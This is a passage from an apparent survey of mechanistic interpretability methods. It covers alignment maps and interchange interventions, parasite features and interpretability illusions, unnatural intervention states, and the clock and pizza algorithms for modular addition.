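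Sutter and colleagues then trained networks to follow a known procedure. The task involves three pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. Two different procedures give the right answer on every input. One checks whether the left and middle pairs both match, and whether the middle and right pairs both match, then answers yes if either check succeeds. The other checks whether the middle pair matches, and whether either outer pair does, then answers yes if both checks succeed. To make a network follow one of these procedures, the researchers trained it to give the right answers on ordinary inputs and, after interchange interventions on chosen neurons, the answers that the procedure predicts.

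With linear maps, the test could identify which procedure a network had learned. In the second layer, where the researchers had trained the networks to represent the variables, the right procedure scored almost perfectly and the wrong one scored about 75% or 65%, depending on the network. With non-linear maps, both procedures scored close to 100%. This is worse than the result for random weights, because the test failed to distinguish a network's actual mechanism from one it had not been trained to use.

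The experiments on language models used Pythia, a family of models whose developers also released copies saved during training. In the indirect-object task, the model reads a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" and should continue with "Juana". The proposed procedure has one internal variable, which records whether the second sentence begins with the first or second of the two names, and it outputs the other name.

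Sutter and colleagues tested models of four sizes, and only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters (weights) learned the task. Non-linear maps still matched the procedure to all four, including the two smaller ones, with 31 million and 70 million parameters. With random weights, the match was perfect at every size. The models that failed the task and those with random weights cannot be following the procedure on the unaltered texts, because they do not reliably give its answers.

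Training reduced how powerful the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly even before training and throughout it. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. Training seems to put the relevant information into a form that a simpler map can use, and this change is better evidence about the model than any single perfect score.

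### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers can face too many explanations even when the maps are simple. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR, a logical operation that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is.

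They first listed the possible circuits and ran each one with the rest of the network removed, finding 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each of these circuits as logical operations, so that each neuron's interpretation was consistent with those of the neurons feeding into it. They found 45,543 such interpretations, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

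Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from procedures to the network. They took two procedures for XOR, looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, and found 159 matches. Both procedures matched the network, and a single procedure could match it in several places. So the evidence did not single out a circuit, an interpretation of a circuit, a procedure or a location.

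As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' behaviour.

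The logic tasks probably exaggerate the problem. Apart from random noise, XOR has only four possible inputs and therefore 16 combinations of base and source, so different procedures can easily agree on all of them. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction was no longer statistically significant beyond four operations. Richer tasks may reduce the number further, but the digit network suggests that more than one explanation may still remain.

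Some kinds of ambiguity are more serious than others. Finding a variable in two places need not be a contradiction, because a network may pass it from layer to layer or keep a spare copy. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an exact match under interventions does not by itself show where a variable is represented. Finding two different procedures for the same behaviour is a bigger problem, at least if the researcher wants to know whether the network uses the intended one.

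Méloux and colleagues consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network may accept several explanations. But a developer who asks whether a network adds by carrying needs to know whether another procedure fits just as well. Choosing the smallest circuit would not settle this, because size did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a different account.

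### Allowing only linear maps

The obvious way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers do. This rules out the arbitrary choices that the proof relies on. In a layer with 500 neurons, a rotation is completely determined by where it sends 500 independent directions, but the proof needs a separate choice for every mixed pair of codes, and there can be millions of such pairs. The restriction also worked in several of the experiments, where linear maps identified the procedure that a network had been trained to follow and scored well on Pythia only once the model could do the task.

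The way networks compute gives some reason to allow only linear maps. Neurons take weighted sums of their inputs, so the next layer can easily use information that lies along a direction. A map that needs eight layers to recover a variable may be doing computation that the network never does.

But allowing only linear maps assumes the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store the variables that matter along directions. Networks compute non-linear functions, so they may not store everything this way. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as the direction of a pattern of activations and the symbol's position as the pattern's size, so when a symbol appeared twice, both occurrences lay along the same line. When they wrote, Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that stored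 a variable of a procedure non-linearly.

A failed search for a linear map is therefore ambiguous, because the network may lack the variable or store it in some other form. In the task with three pairs of objects, Sutter and colleagues saw the linear score for one procedure rise in the last two layers during training and then fall, while the non-linear score stayed near perfect. They hypothesize that the network may have first stored the variables simply and later changed to a more complicated code. A linear search cannot test this because it assumes that storage is linear.

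*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignment maps can connect the same network and procedure. It restricts the maps further, using linear maps with a limit on how much they can magnify their input. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports false matches with some linear maps too, so linearity alone does not rule them out.

### Weighing complexity against accuracy

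Researchers can try maps of increasing complexity and report how the accuracy changes, instead of choosing one kind of map in advance. They had a similar debate about probes, because a powerful probe may learn to work out a property itself instead of finding it in the network's activations. Proposed solutions included measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, reporting the trade-off between its complexity and its accuracy, and counting the information needed to describe it.

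For alignment maps, this approach would have revealed the difference between the trained and untrained Pythia models. Both reach perfect accuracy with an eight-layer map, so the best score alone doesn't distinguish them, but only the trained model reaches perfect accuracy with a one-layer map.

The approach has no rule for deciding how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. Suppose one procedure scores 90% with a rotation and another scores 99% with a two-layer map. The second may be the better explanation, or the extra layers may account for the higher score. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They note that the debate about probes never produced an agreed answer, and they recommend deciding case by case, depending on whether there is independent reason to expect linear storage.

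### Random weights as a control

A researcher can also run the same search on a network of the same design with random weights, as Geiger, Wu and colleagues did in their original study of distributed alignment search. If the random network scores as well as the trained one, the score is not evidence of what training produced. This control is easy to run and would have immediately revealed the problem with the perfect matches for Pythia. Checking whether the model can do the task is even easier, and would have ruled out the two smaller models.

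A trained network can beat a random one simply because training has made some relevant information easier to recover, so passing the control is not enough to show that the network follows the proposed procedure. In the experiments with three pairs of objects, the right and wrong procedures both scored close to 100% with non-linear maps, whereas random networks often scored a little above 80%. Researchers therefore also need to compare rival procedures on the same trained network, with the same kind of map.

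Subtracting the control's score from the trained network's score also doesn't measure how much mechanism was found, because a random network can be easier to match than a trained one. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after full training than with random weights. Sutter and colleagues think the activations of these models may have bunched together late in training, which would make the input harder for the map to recover. A random network would not have this problem, because it has not learned to discard any information about the input.

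### Prediction on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They keep their minimal notion of implementation and say the theorem clarifies the sense in which a network implements every suitable procedure. They accept this because such a match provides exactly the control they think a causal explanation should provide. In the example of the memorised table, the researcher can make the network answer as if there were no carry and can change one variable without disturbing the others.

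On this view, our sense that the table "doesn't really carry" is about the quality of the explanation. Geiger and colleagues see little more that we could ask for if we cared only about a fixed list of inputs. But we have usually observed only a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do in other cases or after further training, and the task itself may be open-ended. A good explanation should help with these predictions, and a translation built separately for each known input cannot. We can't predict how the network will handle 127 + 35 from the codes for sums up to 99 + 99, but if it adds by carrying, we have reason to expect that it will carry there too.

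Another experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this distinction. In their main experiments on the indirect-object task, the test sentences were new to the map, but the names in them could be familiar. When the test names were all new too, even the non-linear map failed on the 410-million-parameter model with random weights. On the trained model, the non-linear map remained perfect and the linear map still did reasonably well. Apparently, the match for the random network had depended on particular names, while the trained model's match reflected something it does with names in general.

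The experiment also shows that testing the map on new sentences was not enough to expose the false match, because the map could still succeed by relying on the familiar names. A researcher therefore has to guess which features of the inputs the map might rely on and change those. Geiger and colleagues write that the trivial maps proved very hard to find in practice, but this is true mainly of the procedure that stores the first object. Most of the other maps, once trained, scored highly on new pairs of the same kind.

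Success on new inputs is better evidence that a match is non-trivial than that it identifies the right procedure. Both procedures for the three pairs of objects scored close to 100% on new pairs of inputs, although each network had been trained to follow only one of them. Because the two procedures always give the same answer, predictions of a network's behaviour can distinguish them only where the network starts to make mistakes, and only if the procedures would fail in different ways.

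## False matches under simple matchings

*Parasite Features* describes how even linear maps can produce false matches. A network may have one direction that separates inputs by some property and another that changes its output, without using the first to set the second. A learned map can combine the two directions into a single coordinate, which the paper calls a parasite feature. Swapping that coordinate between inputs then changes the output according to the property, as if the network used the property to choose its output.

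### Making gender control the verb

Suppose a language model handles English verbs correctly. It continues both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" with "is", and one direction in some layer controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose we then add a neuron to this layer that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's behavior.

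Suppose a researcher proposes that the model gives masculine subjects singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. This is absurd, but a rotation can make it look right. Write the relevant part of the state as (*g*, *n*), where *g* is the activation of the inert neuron and *n* is the position along the direction for verb number. The verb is plural if *n* is above zero. Both subjects are singular, so "man" might give (−1, −0.5) and "woman" (1, −0.5). The researcher rotates the axes by 45 degrees:

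*u* = (*g* + *n*)/√2  *v* = (*n* − *g*)/√2

She copies *u* from "woman" into the run on "man" and leaves *v* unchanged. Rotating back gives the state (0, 0.5), so the verb becomes "are". Copying *u* from "man" into the run on "woman" gives (0, −1.5), so the verb is "is". Both results match the absurd procedure's predictions.

If she copied both coordinates, the state for "man" would become the state for "woman", and the verb would still be "is". Copying *u* raises *n* by 1 and copying *v* lowers it by 1, so the effects cancel. The rotation has split a change that does not affect the verb into two parts with opposite effects, and the test uses only one of them.

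A rotation can do this only if the property separates the inputs widely enough. If the inert neuron's two values were −0.4 and 0.4, the best rotation would raise *n* only to −0.1, and the verb would stay singular. Other linear maps can amplify the difference. With the coordinates *u* = *g* and *v* = *n* − 2*g*, copying *u* changes the state for "man" from (−0.4, −0.5) to (0.4, 1.1), which makes the verb plural.

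*Parasite Features* proves that some invertible linear map can join two such directions under fairly mild conditions. The main condition is that inputs with the same value of the property lie close together along the separating direction. Otherwise, amplifying that direction enough to change the verb when the gender changes might also change the verb when one feminine subject replaces another. A second theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. Neither theorem requires the network to connect the two directions.

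### Verbs and sums in real models

The researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations to look for parasite features. Each map rotates the whole state and then applies a linear map to two of the rotated coordinates. The intervention swaps the first of these two coordinates.

Researchers trained maps in Pythia-1b to make gender control verb number, using 400 pairs of sentences, and tested them on 50 new pairs. Because a sentence has many acceptable continuations, they measured how much a swap changed the odds of the intended verb form over the other. The flexible maps had a strong effect in many layers, and a larger one than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best flexible map multiplied the odds by about 17 and the best rotation by about 8. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied them by about 12, so allowing only rotations would not have weakened the false match there.

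This result would not mislead anyone, because the model's ordinary outputs show that it does not follow the procedure. The other main experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, is more worrying. This model adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy. A hypothesis from a published benchmark is that it computes a carry, although rotations had failed to find one. If it does, copying the carry value from 18 + 11, which is zero, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. With the flexible maps, swaps in layer 20 usually gave the predicted answer, even on sums not used for training.

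The researchers then moved the states of randomly chosen sums to different points in the plane formed by the two special coordinates and recorded how the answers changed. Sums with and without a carry formed separate groups along one diagonal, but both groups lay in a region where the answer did not change. The answer rose or fell by ten only when they moved the state along the other diagonal. Moving a sum with a carry to where the sums without one lie would therefore leave its answer unchanged, as copying both coordinates did in the gender example. By contrast, the verb does depend on whether the subject is singular or plural, and in that case the real inputs lay inside the regions for their own outputs.

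The researchers also trained maps to make the carry change the answer by another amount, such as 7. For every amount from 1 to 10, the swaps worked at least 96.6% of the time, so the search would evidently have succeeded whether or not the model carried. Finally, they removed the plane from the model's state. Accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%. This is the weakest of the three results, because other components may have compensated. Together, the three results are good evidence that Llama does not use this plane to carry, though it may still store a carry in some other form.

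Unfamiliar test words do not always expose a parasite feature, although they exposed a false match in a random network in the last section. In another task, Llama read sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding" and completed a statement about their sentiment. The researchers trained a map to make the sentiment depend on whether the noun was a kind of food or entertainment. The map worked on nouns and adjectives absent from its training data, multiplying the odds of the intended sentiment by about 37. One warning sign was that swaps between two nouns of the same kind also shifted the sentiment, which a variable for the kind of noun should not do.

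Calling a match parasitic assumes that the network handles the two directions independently, and the researchers admit that independence is hard to define. They suggest that the assumption generally holds if the two properties are unrelated in the training data, as gender and verb number are in English, or if moving along the separating direction does not affect the boundary between outputs. In arithmetic, a carry should raise the tens digit, so the evidence has to come from inside the network.

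### An earlier illusion and the reply to it

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a similar problem, which they called an interpretability illusion. Their toy network copies its input *x* to its output through three neurons with activations (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second activation plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected, so it cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but never varies. Only the third neuron carries *x* to the output.

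Swapping the state along the direction halfway between the first two neurons, with an input of 5 as the source and 1 as the base, changes the activations to (3, 2, 1) and the output to 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap works perfectly, although neither of these neurons normally carries the signal to the output. The disconnected neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and the swap transfers this difference to the dormant neuron.

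Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for whether the repeated name came first or second. They searched among the 3,072 neurons of a position-by-position block in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. These neurons affect the rest of the model only through 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activation space are disconnected. For comparison, they also searched the residual stream, the list of activations to which every layer adds. The figures show how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed, with more than 100% meaning that the preference reversed:

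| What the researchers swapped | In the block | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

The learned direction in the block had a considerable effect, but most of it depended on activations that cannot influence the output. Swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction in the block was illusory and the one in the residual stream was genuine. They found directions with even stronger effects after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, which suggests that such directions do not reflect something the block has learned.

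Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that there is nothing wrong with a direction that lies partly in the disconnected space. Earlier layers move the state in many directions as the input varies, and some of that movement has no effect on later layers. A direction that tracks a variable faithfully will usually include some of this movement.

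They illustrated this with the third neuron of the toy network, which everybody agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), which adds nothing to the output. Swapping along the remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2), changes the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test that exposed the illusion would wrongly reject the third neuron.

This calculation depends on leaving the remainder at its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, gives an output of 5, so the third neuron passes. The illusory direction also passes, because in a network with one output, every direction that affects the output leaves the same remainder. The toy network therefore supports neither side's view of the test, though the general point about ignored movement still holds.

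Researchers also disagreed about how to interpret the GPT-2 result. The swap in the block changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues regarded as a failure to find anything. They pointed out that if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the model's preference for that name halves but its answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues considered the effect significant because several components usually contribute to an answer, and three effects of this size would reverse it.

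The illusion and the parasite feature both combine a direction that separates inputs with a direction that changes the output. In the illusion, the network does not use the first direction, the second is normally inactive, and both concern the same variable. In a parasite feature, the network may use the first direction for something else, the second may be active in ordinary use, and the two may concern unrelated properties. *Parasite Features* treats the illusion as a special case. The reply by Wu and colleagues does not answer the broader problem, because the fault in a parasite feature is the connection that the map adds, which is a fault even when both directions are active.

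### Pushing a network into unnatural states

Interventions can also mislead by producing internal states that no input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. They prove that most shapes other than boxes aligned with the axes have the same problem. They also found that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, produce unnatural states in practice.

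Such states can be harmless. If later layers respond only to the sign of a coordinate, an unusual value with the right sign makes no difference to the output. The danger is that an unnatural state may activate a mechanism that the network does not otherwise use. Grant and colleagues give an example with three neurons that read a state of four numbers:

*a*₁ = max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

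*a*₂ = max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5)

*a*₃ = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

The network outputs "A" if any of the three neurons is above zero. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third neuron is inactive for all four states.

A common way to turn B into A is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The first B state becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the answer changes to "A" as intended. But only the third neuron is active, so this success isn't evidence of how the network normally recognises A.

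The damage may also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a number supplied by the context can produce a third answer, "C". Natural states give "C" only when this number is above 1.25, but the altered state gives it above 0.75. Someone who tested the intervention only with numbers below 0.75 would not detect the damage.

### Safeguards

A simple precaution is to compare the effect of a learned direction with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain what the comparison measures. Let Δ be the difference between the source state and the base state, and let *w* give the output's sensitivity to each coordinate. For small changes, swapping along a direction *d* of length 1 changes the output by about

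(*d* · Δ)(*d* · *w*)

The effects of a full set of perpendicular directions add up to the effect of the whole swap. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole swap only if the others together move the output the opposite way, as *v* did in the gender example. Distributed alignment search usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to select such directions. On one benchmark, its median score was two to three times that of a whole swap. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that the search was trained to match the effect of the whole swap.

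This comparison would flag both the gender example and the illusory direction in GPT-2. However, an effect larger than that of the whole swap does not prove that a match is false, since the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted in the residual stream also had one. The comparison also does not help when the procedure predicts an answer that belongs to neither input, such as 81 in the addition example. A researcher can then swap the whole learned plane instead.

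Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because information from earlier components cannot bypass a swap there. They also advise checking what a direction does inside the model, not just its effect on the output. Searching in the residual stream guards against dormant pathways but not against parasite features, which the researchers found there.

Wu and colleagues ask for many training pairs and separate test inputs. This catches maps that fit only their training data, such as the directions that Makelov and colleagues trained on single pairs of facts in another experiment. But the sentiment map would still pass. A better control for parasite features is to repeat the search with a variable that the network could not plausibly use, such as a carry worth seven. If that search also succeeds, success with the plausible variable is weak evidence that the network uses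 it.

To limit unnatural states, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to the search. It measures the distance between the altered state and the average of natural states that have the values the swap should produce. In the gender example, that average would be the state for "woman", which gives a singular verb, so the search could not both satisfy the penalty and produce a plural verb. In a language model based on Llama, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In small synthetic networks, maps that stayed closer to natural states also worked better on unfamiliar classes of input. Grant and colleagues warn that reducing the distance does not rule out an active hidden mechanism. They recommend testing interventions in different contexts, although it is impossible to test every context.

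They also suggest moving altered states to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In the three-neuron example, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The third neuron becomes inactive and the answer returns to "B". But this state is the midpoint between the two natural A states, and the network does not classify it as A. A mixture of natural states can be unnatural, so this safeguard may reject an intervention for the wrong reason.

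## One task solved in different ways: modular addition

Several explanations can fit one network, as the small XOR networks showed. A related problem is deciding whether different networks that learn the same task follow the same procedure. Modular addition is the best-studied example. Researchers have analysed small networks for this task in great detail but still disagree about whether the networks use one procedure or two.

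### Numbers on circles

Addition modulo *n* wraps around after *n* − 1, as hours do on a clock. Modulo 12, 4 + 11 is 3, because 15 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 12.

The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 4 comes after 3. In training it learns a list of activations for each number, called an embedding. Part of the embedding often places the number *t* on a circle, at the point

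(cos(2π*kt*/*n*), sin(2π*kt*/*n*))

where the frequency *k* is a whole number. With *n* = 12 and *k* = 1, neighbouring numbers are 30 degrees apart, like the hours on a clock face. With *k* = 5 they are 150 degrees apart, so the numbers appear around the circle in a different order. Networks usually learn several circles with different frequencies.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer used such circles to add modulo 113. They had trained it on 30% of the possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the others right too. They concluded that it adds the angles *x* and *y* of the two numbers with the identities

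cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

It then scores every possible answer by how close its angle is to that of *x* + *y*. On a single circle of 113 numbers, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answer scores 0.998. But this network used five frequencies, each with its own circle, and a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the number after it scores about −2.

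The evidence came from the weights and interventions. The embeddings and activations varied periodically at the five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency, and replacing their activations with the formula's values left the accuracy unchanged. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs considerably worsened performance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. Barez and colleagues still present the trigonometric identities as the algorithm that analysis recovers from such networks.

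### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this procedure the clock and argued that some networks use a different one, the pizza. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to give both numbers the same weight. The clock has to multiply coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. Ordinary attention can help with this, because the weight it gives to one token can depend on another. Fixed attention can only add the two embeddings.

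Both procedures are easy to follow on a single circle with *n* = 12. The number 4 is at 120 degrees and 11 is at 330 degrees.

The clock adds the angles. For 4 + 11 the total is 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90 degrees, the position of 3. For 1 + 2 it adds 30 and 60 degrees and also gets 90. In both cases, the identities give the point (0, 1).

The pizza adds the two points as vectors:

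- 4 + 11: (−0.50, 0.87) + (0.87, −0.50) = (0.37, 0.37)
- 1 + 2: (0.87, 0.50) + (0.50, 0.87) = (1.37, 1.37)

Both results lie on the line through the centre at 45 degrees, but the first vector has length 0.52 and the second 1.93. The sum 6 + 9 also equals 3 modulo 12, and its vector, (−1, −1), is on the same line on the other side of the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network can determine the answer from the vector's line. The regions closest to each line look like slices of pizza.

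The lengths differ because of two identities for sums:

cos *x* + cos *y* = 2cos((*x* − *y*)/2) · cos((*x* + *y*)/2)

sin *x* + sin *y* = 2cos((*x* − *y*)/2) · sin((*x* + *y*)/2)

Setting *x* = 2π*a*/*n* and *y* = 2π*b*/*n* turns the vector sum into

2cos(π(*a* − *b*)/*n*) · (cos(π(*a* + *b*)/*n*), sin(π(*a* + *b*)/*n*))

The part in the long brackets is a vector of length 1 at half the angle of *a* + *b*. If *a* + *b* passes *n*, this half-angle changes by 180 degrees, so the vector points in the opposite direction along the same line. The factor in front depends only on the difference between *a* and *b*. It is 2cos(105°) = −0.52 for 4 + 11 and 2cos(15°) = 1.93 for 1 + 2.

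The network still has to double the half-angle and ignore the side of the centre. Absolute values can do both, and two neurons can compute an absolute value because |*u*| = max(0, *u*) + max(0, −*u*). Zhong and colleagues give a simple version that starts from the average (*u*, *v*) of the two points and computes

(|*u*| − |*v*|, (|*u* + *v*| − |*u* − *v*|)/√2)

The result is (0, 0.97) for 1 + 2, (0, 0.26) for 4 + 11 and (0, 0.71) for 6 + 9. All three point to 90 degrees, the position of 3. For other answers the direction is only approximately right, and the trained networks use a more complicated version.

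The two procedures therefore give a candidate answer *c* different scores:

- Clock: cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*)
- Pizza: |cos(π(*a* − *b*)/*n*)| · cos(2π(*a* + *b* − *c*)/*n*)

With the clock, the right answer leads its nearest rival by 0.13 for both 1 + 2 and 4 + 11. With the pizza, the lead is 0.13 for 1 + 2 but only 0.03 for 4 + 11. The pizza fails completely when the two numbers are opposite each other. The vectors for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both zero, so they can't be used to tell the answers, 8 and 10, apart.

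Other circles can make up for this. On a circle that spaces the numbers twice as far apart, 1 and 7 both land at 60 degrees and 2 and 8 both land at 120 degrees, so 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are easy to tell apart. The pizza network that Zhong and colleagues studied most closely had learned a double-spaced circle for each of its three main circles, although these extra circles contributed little to its final answers.

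### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues turned these differences into two measures. To calculate the first, distance irrelevance, researchers group the pairs (*a*, *b*) by their difference, find the standard deviation of the right answer's score within each group, and divide the average by the standard deviation over all pairs. The result is 0 if the score depends only on the difference, as in an ideal pizza, and close to 1 if the difference does not matter.

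Gradient symmetricity compares how an output responds to small changes in the two embeddings. A pizza uses only their sum, so nudging either embedding has the same effect and the measure is 1. In a clock, the effect of nudging one embedding depends on the other number's position. Under the clock formula, the similarity between the two effects is the cosine of the angle between the numbers, so it is −0.87 for 4 + 11, 0.87 for 1 + 2, and zero on average over all pairs.

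| | Network with fixed attention | Network with ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |

The network with fixed attention resembles the pizza algorithm on both measures. The other network is much closer to the clock algorithm, but its 33% is well above the zero that the clock formula implies, so it may not be a pure clock.

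Another test kept only one circle of the embedding at a time. In the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the outputs and the clock formula about 75%. The comparison matters more than either figure because the two formulas are strongly correlated. If a network followed one exactly, the other would still explain about 81% of the variance (8/π²). The 95% that Nanda and colleagues reported for the clock formula is therefore good evidence that their network did not follow the pizza formula alone, whereas 80% would not have been.

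With a single circle, the fixed-attention network was right on only 32.8% of pairs. Its accuracy fell to zero at certain differences between the two numbers, as the pizza procedure predicts. The ordinary-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with mixtures of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm, and wider networks switched at a higher share. The change was fairly sharp but continuous, and a network could in principle use the clock algorithm for some of its circles and the pizza algorithm for others. Most networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings, as did about 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers.

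### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are versions of a single procedure, which approximates the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to this theorem, if *n* is a product of numbers with no common factors, the remainders from dividing by those numbers identify any whole number below *n*. Since 12 = 3 × 4, one can add 4 and 11 modulo 12 by doing two smaller sums. Modulo 3 the sum is 1 + 2 = 0, so the answer is 0, 3, 6 or 9. Modulo 4 it is 0 + 3 = 3, so the answer is 3, 7 or 11, and only 3 is on both lists.

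A network can use a circle to do one of these smaller sums. With *n* = 12 and a frequency of 4, the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9 all land on the same point, so a neuron that reads this circle responds only to the remainder they share when divided by 3. Mathematicians call such a set a coset. If *n* is prime, as 59 is, every number has its own point on every circle. A neuron still responds to a group of numbers that lie near each other, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each circle gives higher scores to a group that contains the answer, and the answer has the highest total when the scores from all the circles are added.

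They tested the account on transformers of both kinds and on networks without attention, with one to four layers. The input to a first-layer neuron was almost always close to a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b* with the same frequency:

cos(2π*fa*/*n* + *φ*) + cos(2π*fb*/*n* + *ψ*)

Replacing the neurons with fitted waves preserved the networks' accuracy over a wide range of training settings, although later layers of the transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

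The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of *n*, as the account predicts. According to the researchers' formula, four random frequencies for *n* = 59, or eight for *n* = 5,900, are enough to give at least an even chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. One-layer networks without learned embeddings were an exception and used about *n*/2 frequencies.

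The best evidence comes from *n* = 66, which has exact cosets because it has factors. Every kind of network favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets, and neither the clock formula nor the pizza formula explains why. But the networks often learned only one such frequency and combined it with others that do not divide *n*, so they were not following the theorem itself.

The finding that neurons respond to approximate cosets adds less than it seems to, because the definition allows a group of any size, and McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every wave-like neuron satisfies it. Their procedure excludes some alternatives, such as a memorised table of sums, but it doesn't exclude clock or pizza circuits, and they don't intend it to. They compare the procedure to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures, and they accept that clock and pizza circuits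 may compute the same features in very different ways.

Their account therefore allows for a real difference between the two. They suggest that the account belongs at Marr's top level, but that level contains only the task of adding modulo *n* and the reason for doing it. Combining evidence from several circles is a way of doing the task, so the account is better seen as describing an algorithm with many details left open.

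### The shape of the activations

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that clock and pizza networks are nearly the same in detail. They grouped the neurons that share a frequency and recorded the inputs to the whole group for every pair of numbers modulo 59. This gives a cloud of 3,481 points, and its shape depends on how the network has combined the two numbers:

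- **Added angles** produce a circle, because all pairs with the same answer land on the same point.
- **Added vectors** produce a filled disc, because pairs with the same answer spread out along a line.
- **Two separate angles** produce a torus, the surface of a ring, which takes up four dimensions here.

They proved that if each neuron receives one wave in *a* and one in *b*, the cloud is a disc when the two waves' phases match and a torus when the phases are independent, and it cannot be a circle in either case.

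They then examined two of the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, a pizza and a clock. In both, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc. The disc's filled interior counts against the clock interpretation, but the 99% figure does not, since a circle also lies in a plane. In a network that received the two embeddings side by side, the points formed a torus instead.

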